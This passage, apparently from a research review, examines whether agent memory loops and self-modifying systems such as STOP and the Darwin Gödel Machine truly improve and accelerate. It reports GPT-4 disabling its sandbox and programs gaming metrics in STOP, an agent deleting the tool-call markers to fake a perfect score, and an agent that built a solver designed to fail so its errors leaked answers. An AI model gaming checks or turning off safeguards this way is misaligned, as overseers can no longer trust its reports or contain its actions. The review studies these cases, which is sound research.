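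In chess, the models with the smallest improvements often didn't use their memories. Luna used nothing from its memory in about 98% of the decisions where something in it was relevant, and Gemini did the same in about 87%. For Fable, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol, the figure was 2% to 6%. These four also made fewer mistakes in such decisions, about 0.16 per decision compared with 0.38 for the rest. But 83% to 99% of the four models' mistakes came while they were using a relevant item from memory.

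Using memory often therefore isn't enough to improve at new tasks. Opus 4.8 used its memory about as often as Fable but gained far less in chess. In Go, the share of decisions where Opus 4.8 used its memory without an identified mistake rose to 93%, but its held-out score fell. Once an agent uses its memory consistently, the quality of the program and how the agent applies it probably matter more.

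Two examples show how hard it can be to turn a lesson into better play. GPT-5.5 kept adding rules against a particular early knight capture. But its program used its opening book, a list of prepared moves, before checking those rules, so it still made the losing capture in round 20. Luna had been losing games by running out of its 64 model calls, so it saved an instruction to play the first move in the list of legal moves. In round 20, 65% of its held-out moves were the first one listed, including one that gave away a knight.

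Across models and games, greater use of the memory went with larger improvements, but this doesn't prove that using the memory caused them. An agent may also use a program more because the program works. Singh and colleagues point out that removing items from memory or forcing the agent to use them would help separate these explanations.

### What the experiment does not separate

The chess agents had unusually good feedback. After each training game, Stockfish at its highest skill level graded every move on a scale from acceptable to blunder. The Go and Hex agents got simpler automatic feedback, such as whether the player had missed an immediate win in Hex. No expert graded the moves in NetHack, though the models started with an expert-written guide. Opus 5.5's gain in NetHack is evidence that a loop can improve without an expert marking every mistake.

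It is also unclear how much the agents learned from playing. A model that knows how chess engines work could write one before its first game, given enough calls. The experiment has no comparison in which a model spends the same amount on writing and testing tools without seeing any game results. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest such a test.

The engines also used computation during the held-out games that the learning cost doesn't include. In one game, Opus 5's engine searched 225,000 positions for a single move, while Stockfish could search only 20,000. The later agent was running a large search that the original agent had no ready-made program for. This wasn't an unfair advantage over Stockfish, which uses its search far more efficiently.

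Finally, each model had only one run in each setting, so repeated runs might rank the models differently.

### Smaller gains on everyday software tasks

IBM Research tested its own memory system on AppWorld in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, using GPT-4.1. The system splits past attempts into steps such as logging in or filtering a list, removes names and other specific details, and writes tips for each kind of step. For a new task, a model chooses five tips to add to the prompt. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three variants each, and an agent completes a scenario only if it completes every variant. The success rates reported in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* were:

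| Task set | Tasks, no memory | Tasks, with tips | Scenarios, no memory | Scenarios, with tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 69.6% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Source of tips, first set | 86.7% | 91.1% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| Source of tips, second set | 77.2% | 89.5% | 47.4% | 73.7% |

In three of the four comparisons, the gain was larger on the tasks the tips came from than on held-out ones. But the agent also improved on held-out tasks, completing 123 of 168 instead of 117, and 36 of 56 scenarios instead of 28.

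With tips, the agent solved six more tasks and completed eight more scenarios, because its remaining failures fell in fewer scenarios. Without memory, its 51 failed tasks were spread across 28 scenarios, compared with 45 across 20 with tips. The tips seem to have helped mainly by making the agent more consistent across similar tasks. Six of the eight extra scenarios were among the 21 hardest.

These are small numbers, with a single result for each configuration. The researchers used the held-out tasks to test five ways of writing and selecting tips. The 64.3% is the best scenario result of the five, so it is probably somewhat too high. The worst version completed 66.7% of tasks and 48.2% of scenarios, slightly below the agent without memory.

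*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same IBM group, gives the same held-out figures, so it isn't an independent replication. Jayaram and colleagues attribute the gain to memory because the model and the control program stayed the same. That is reasonable, but without an equal-compute or swapped-memory comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the tips. They call the results evidence of feasibility, not a complete evaluation.

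### Reflexion and Voyager

The best-known early gains came in 2023, when Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on household tasks and programming. They reported that it solved 91% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4. Both results came from repeated attempts at the same problems, so they don't measure performance on new ones.

Voyager came closer to a held-out test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 explore Minecraft, write short programs for actions such as making a shovel, and save those that worked. Another GPT-4 call judged from the game state whether each program had succeeded. The team, from NVIDIA and several universities, then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it hadn't seen, such as making a compass. Each version had three attempts at each task:

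| Agent | Successful attempts | Average iterations for solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its saved programs | 12 of 12 | 18 to 21 |
| Voyager without them | 11 of 12 | 26 to 36 |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 12 | |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's programs | 4 of 12 | 30 to 39 |

Removing the saved programs mainly made Voyager slower, since it could nearly always write new ones within the 50-iteration limit. Another agent given these programs solved some tasks it had never solved without them. These differences are rough estimates because each task was attempted only three times.

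### When the same task returns

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, report larger gains on 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank. They tested Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. The agent attempted each task four times and could search about 700 policy documents even without memory. When Mistral Large learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate over the four attempts was 1.6 times its no-memory rate. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the no-memory rate, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory.

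First attempts are more relevant to performance on new tasks. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so its memory could collect lessons from other tasks along the way. Yet its success rate on first attempts was about the same as without memory, and the gain appeared when it repeated tasks. If the lessons were available as soon as the agent wrote them, they helped little or not at all with other tasks from the same bank.

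The agent may simply have stored the corrected answers. *Continual-ARC* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the agent a new version of a puzzle each time that type of puzzle returns.

### What the successful loops have in common

All these systems received outside feedback. The board games had results and automatic comments on the moves, Minecraft had error messages and a visible inventory, and AppWorld's apps returned errors when the agent used them wrongly. But feedback isn't enough. Luna and Fable both had Stockfish's comments on their training games, but only Fable improved. Ye and colleagues gave their web agents the true result of every task, but their best memory method still produced no clear gain.

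In the games, the agents could also save their lessons as code, which seems to help. A program can carry out a search the same way every time, while an agent has to find, understand and follow a note each time. Code is also easier to test. But a program that runs can still play badly, as Opus 5's failed Go tool shows. Code also isn't required, since the AppWorld gains came from written tips.

The third common feature is that the tasks have recurring parts, without which a lesson from one task couldn't help with another. Every chess game follows the same rules and starts from the same position. Minecraft recipes don't change from world to world, and many AppWorld tasks involve the same login steps.

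Memory helps less reliably on exam questions and programming problems, which often have less in common with one another. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing methods for storing or retrieving information on five sets of these problems, with two frozen models. In 16 of the 50 comparisons, the model did worse with the method than without memory. Their own method, BEAM, beat the no-memory model in all ten of its comparisons and raised the average by five to six points. BEAM uses a second, smaller model to predict which memories will help with the current problem. That model's weights change as feedback arrives, so the gain doesn't come from a fully frozen system.

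A specialised memory may not help even when tasks have recurring structure. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark by Asawa and colleagues (2026) with a hidden pattern that only an agent with some form of memory can exploit. Keeping recent history in the prompt worked better than several specialised memory systems. This fits the earlier evidence that repeated consolidation can damage a memory, and it makes recent history a useful baseline for any new design.

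### New ability, stored knowledge or better use of old ability?

A gain on held-out tasks can come from facts the model lacked, more reliable use of what it could already do, or a new ability. In the invoice example, the date format that Bauer in Munich uses is a stored fact. A reminder to check the supplier's country helps the model use what it already knows. A saved program that checks thousands of invoices would let the system do a job that the model couldn't do in a single prompt.

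Chess has examples of more than one kind, including stored knowledge about a single position. After Sol made a bad queen move in a training game, it added that move in that exact position to a list of moves to avoid. Two rounds later, the position came up in a held-out game, and the engine chose a better move. When Singh and colleagues deleted the entry, later versions of the engine played the bad move again. The entry helped in a held-out game because chess games often begin alike, so keeping training and held-out games separate doesn't rule out stored answers.

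The rest of Sol's engine is more general, since it can search positions that neither the model nor the program has seen. The model with the engine can beat opponents that the model alone almost never beat. This is a new ability for the whole system, but the frozen model wrote the engine, so the loop made usable an ability that the model already had.

The AppWorld and Voyager results look more like better use of existing ability. GPT-4.1 already completed most held-out tasks, and the tips made it more consistent. Voyager could solve nearly all its unseen tasks without the saved programs, but it needed more iterations.

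Giving one model's memory to another can show whether the memory helps only the model that wrote it. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the frozen memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points. Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral's memory. The text was therefore useful regardless of which model had written it. But both models faced the same tasks the lessons came from, so the gains could reflect either general advice or stored answers.

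For the chess agents, four further tests would help:

| Test | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| Delete the opening book and the list of moves to avoid, but keep the search | If the gain disappears, it came mainly from stored positions |
| Shuffle the pieces behind the pawns at the start of each game | If the gain survives, the engine works beyond familiar openings |
| Let the original model write and test an engine on the same budget, without game results | If it plays as well, the training games added little |
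| Give the finished engine to a model that failed to improve | If that model now wins, its main problem was building the tool |

The third test matters most for claims about learning from experience. None of the four tests would compare the loop with retraining the model on the same games. According to *Continual-ARC*, researchers who use memory because fine-tuning is costly or causes forgetting seldom make that comparison. A frozen model with a good engine may be cheaper, but showing this would require measuring the held-out gains and costs of both approaches.

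## Does such a loop become better at improving itself?

Claude Fable 5's chess program got much stronger over 20 rounds, but the procedure that produced it stayed the same. Recursive self-improvement also requires that procedure to improve, so that later gains come faster or take fewer resources.

Suppose a system completes 100 tasks an hour and a loop revises it five times. Three hypothetical loops add the following numbers of tasks an hour:

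| Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking gains | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Constant gains | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Compounding gains | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 74.4 |

The score rises every round in all three loops, but only the third gains more from each round than from the one before. The first will never add more than 20 tasks an hour, however long it runs. The second keeps improving the system, but its fifth revision improves it no more than the first did.

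*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard for AI progress as a whole. It defines acceleration as self-sustaining only if the growth rate rises while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. A system that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 makes a larger gain each time, but its growth rate stays at 10%, so it isn't accelerating in this sense. The third loop in the table is accelerating, because its growth rate rises from 10% to 13.5%. The condition about outside inputs matters for prompt loops too, since later gains may grow only because a developer switched to a better model or allowed more calls halfway through.

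Acceleration is also harder to detect than improvement. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 tasks an hour, the gain between two scores has a standard error of 2.8, and the difference between two successive gains has a standard error of 4.9. In the third loop, the second gain exceeds the first by only 2. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 1 would take about 24 runs.

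Success rates can also hide improvement. They can't exceed 100%, and the tasks left over are usually the hardest, so gains can shrink even while the improver gets better. A more direct test is to save the improver at the start and end of the loop, then give both versions the same new task, starting program, model and budget. If the original raises the success rate from 40% to 46% and the later version raises it from 40% to 52%, the later one is the better improver, even if the loop's own score has levelled off. Testing versions saved at several points would show whether the ability is still growing.

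### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, came close to running this test. Their improver is a short program that sends GPT-4 another program along with a scoring function, asks for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

```
improver_1 = improver_0(score, improver_0, model)
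improver_2 = improver_1(score, improver_1, model)
```

Here `score` runs a candidate improver on sample tasks and averages the scores of the programs it produces. The main task was to work out a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of them mislabelled. Across five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose during the first three rounds.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, which had been through four rounds, and compared it with the original on five other tasks. Both started from the same programs:

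| New task | Starting program | After the original improver | After the rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Hidden rule without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The rewritten improver did better on every task, though by only 1.5 points on one. This is good evidence that a loop with frozen weights can produce a better improver, but it comes from a single improver, chosen because it had done well. Some of the advantage may also come from using more of the allowed calls. On the original task, a simple loop that made all the allowed calls scored 64.2%, compared with about 61% for the original improver.

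The table doesn't show whether the gains compounded. For gains to compound, the rewritten improver would have to be better at writing the next improver, which is a different job from improving a short program for a puzzle. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can be better at one and not the other. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed replacing random strings in the code, which did little harm to the short task programs but damaged the improver itself.

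The model's ability mattered a great deal. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell over the rounds, and only three of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Average performance also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly.

Some of the apparent progress came from gaming the metric. One program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce the limits on calls, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the improver selected them. Later gains could then grow only because the programs were using more calls. GPT-4 also disabled the sandbox, a safety restriction, in about 0.4% of 10,000 proposed improvements, and an explicit warning did not reduce the rate.

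### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for language model agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. (They are a different team from the other Zhangs in the memory studies.)

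The system starts with one coding agent, which has a frozen model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the program picks an agent from an archive. A model proposes a new feature based on that agent's test logs, and the agent adds the feature to its own code. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks and keeps it in the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be picked next.

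Over 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The changes included more precise editing tools, several attempts at each task, and another model call to choose the best attempt. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Nearly a third of the apparent gain was specific to those 50 tasks, as one would expect after choosing the best of many agents.

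Zhang and colleagues also tested each winning agent on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench winner scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The Polyglot winner improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%. The first result is strong evidence of a better system.

In a second search, the original agent wrote every modification. The resulting agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the self-modifying agents improved more on both benchmarks. This suggests that the accumulated changes made the agents better at improving themselves.

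There are two reasons for caution. The later agents could make several attempts at a modification and pick the best, so they may have used more computation per iteration than the original agent did. The outcome of a whole search also depends heavily on chance, and repeating one is slow because a single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks. A more direct test would give the original and final agents the same old agents to modify, with the same budget, and compare the results. Even a clear win for the final agent would not show compounding, because a loop can beat one whose gains taper off without its own gains getting larger.

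The same team recorded a case of metric gaming when they used the system to reduce fake tool calls. In a fake call, the model writes out a command and its result without running anything. The team's program put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool, and the check counted a fake call if the markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions and without fixing the underlying problem. Another agent made real progress but scored 1.67 out of 2, so selection by score alone would have favored the agent that removed the markers. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible.

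### What selected the winners and what stayed fixed

In both systems, people decided what counted as better and kept control of part of the improvement procedure. A third example is autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog overview from 2026, describes it as an agent that edits a small model's training script and keeps a change if one measurement improves. About 20 of 700 changes survived, and together they cut training time by 11%.

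| System | What the loop could change | What selected the winners | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | Scores of the programs it improved | Model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its editing tools | Coding tests, with a preference for agents with few descendants | Model, tests, archive and selection rules |
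| Autoresearch | Another model's training script | One validation measurement | The agent and the rule for keeping changes |

Autoresearch is useful, but it isn't recursive in this form, because a better training script for the small model doesn't make the agent a better researcher. The first two systems are partly recursive. Zhang and colleagues say that their fixed archive and selection rules may limit acceleration, but that evolving those rules too could require far more computation.

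*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers on such systems by what the system improves and by how much people review its changes. Of these papers, 393 concern behaviour during use, 340 training, 318 the evaluator and 139 the research process. Another 60 cover theory and safety. A person may review every change, audit the results of an automatic check, or review nothing.

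Whether a loop runs unattended is a separate question from whether it changes its own procedure. An unattended loop can run the same fixed procedure forever, and a loop that rewrites its procedure may need a person to approve every change. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded refinement, which has a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursion, which changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external standard. They place nearly all the papers in the bounded group. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between the two because it changes some of the machinery but keeps an external test.

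The survey describes research activity and doesn't measure what works. One person checked its largely automatic classification, and the sample favours recent papers, with 74% posted in 2026. It also can't include work that companies keep private. Still, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly concludes that the procedure for making improvements is almost always a fixed program.

Newer systems try to change this. An agent's current score may not predict well what its descendants can do. In the SWE-bench search, scores along the line leading to the best agent twice fell below the parent's before recovering. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring whole branches of the family tree instead of single agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable and achieves gains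 in several domains. Such gains would be evidence of a better system. To test the modification procedure separately, someone would have to move the evolved version to a new domain and compare it with the original there.

Other results from 2026 are less informative about recursion. HarnessX rewrites the code around a model and has a reported average gain of 14.5%, but *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the gain was measured on the same tasks HarnessX had optimised for. The same overview describes the Meta-Agent Challenge, in which agents had a day to build another agent. Only five of 39 configurations beat a simple human-built baseline, and repeating the same prompt could produce either a working agent or a broken one. One agent built a solver that failed on purpose so that its error messages would reveal the answers.

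The frozen model may itself make the gains shrink. Cunningham and colleagues show how progress can come as a temporary spurt if AI speeds up only one of two necessary processes. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 60 for the model's reasoning and 40 for handling tools, and each revision halves the tool time:

```
total time:  100 -> 80 -> 70 -> 65 -> 62.5
time saved:        20    10     5     2.5
```

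Each revision is equally good at its own part of the job, but it saves half as much time as the one before, and the total savings can never exceed 40 minutes. Better prompts could also reduce the reasoning time, so the limit needn't be this strict. The example still shows why a flattening curve is weak evidence that the improver has stopped getting better.

### Is a growing memory a growing ability?

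A mathematical argument seems to point the other way. Ando (2025), in *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data*, proves that under certain assumptions, a loop that reads its own output will grow in "internal complexity" without limit. (Despite the title, the model describes a changing context and doesn't require retraining.)

The growth theorem depends on two assumptions. Once the memory is larger than a threshold `G`, every output must contain more than `G` units of information. The update rule must also enlarge the memory by at least a fixed fraction `d` of that information:

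```
size(M_{t+1}) >= size(M_t) + d * information(output_t)
              >  size(M_t) + d * G
```

If `G` is 100 and `d` is 0.1, a memory that has passed the threshold grows by more than 10 units per iteration, and by more than 10,000 over 1,000 iterations. The proof repeats this step to show that growth is unlimited, but the assumptions already guarantee that every iteration past the threshold adds at least a fixed amount. Because that guaranteed amount is the same for each iteration, the proof would not show that gains compound even if a larger memory meant greater ability.

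A third assumption, injectivity, requires different random choices to produce different outputs. Ando uses it to argue that the memory never settles. The argument also requires the update rule to preserve those differences, because different outputs can result in the same memory. For example, if the program stores only whether an answer passed a test, two differently worded correct answers produce the same entry.

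A loop's memory can grow in size, or score higher on the information measure, without the loop becoming more capable. One measure Ando gives as an example is the number of bits that compression saves, which is largest for repetitive text. A program that appended the same long, repetitive paragraph at every iteration would satisfy the growth theorem without learning anything. Real memories can also violate the assumption about updates, as when a single rewrite erased almost all of Dynamic Cheatsheet's memory.

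Ando also proves that when the context has a size limit, the memory fills up, loses its oldest text and fills up again. This case applies to language models, whose prompts are limited in length even if an external archive keeps growing.

The experiment measured only the length of the text. Llama-3-8B read its own output for ten iterations. With random word choice, the text grew by about 22 tokens per iteration and reached 218, while without randomness it stopped at nine. The model had no task, so the result is not evidence about its competence. The theorem does support a practical warning about computing costs, because a loop that appends everything needs an external limit.

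### Feedback loops across a whole laboratory

AI companies have a larger loop, in which models help researchers build better models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength by multiplying three factors: how much progress research effort produces, how much that effort increases when models improve, and how much models improve with algorithmic progress. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. With their estimates of 1 for the first factor and 6.5 for the third, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, would have to raise research effort by about 15% to reach that threshold. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point, which is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong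 enough" but appear to be strengthening. They call the calibration very rough, with almost no direct evidence on the second factor.

Those figures don't show whether a single prompt loop gets better at improving itself. A laboratory trains new weights, buys chips, hires people and collects data, and a loop with frozen weights does none of these. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. A laboratory's progress could therefore speed up even if none of its prompt loops got better at making improvements. A prompt loop could also get much better at improving code without speeding up the laboratory's progress, if researchers were still waiting for computing time to run their experiments.
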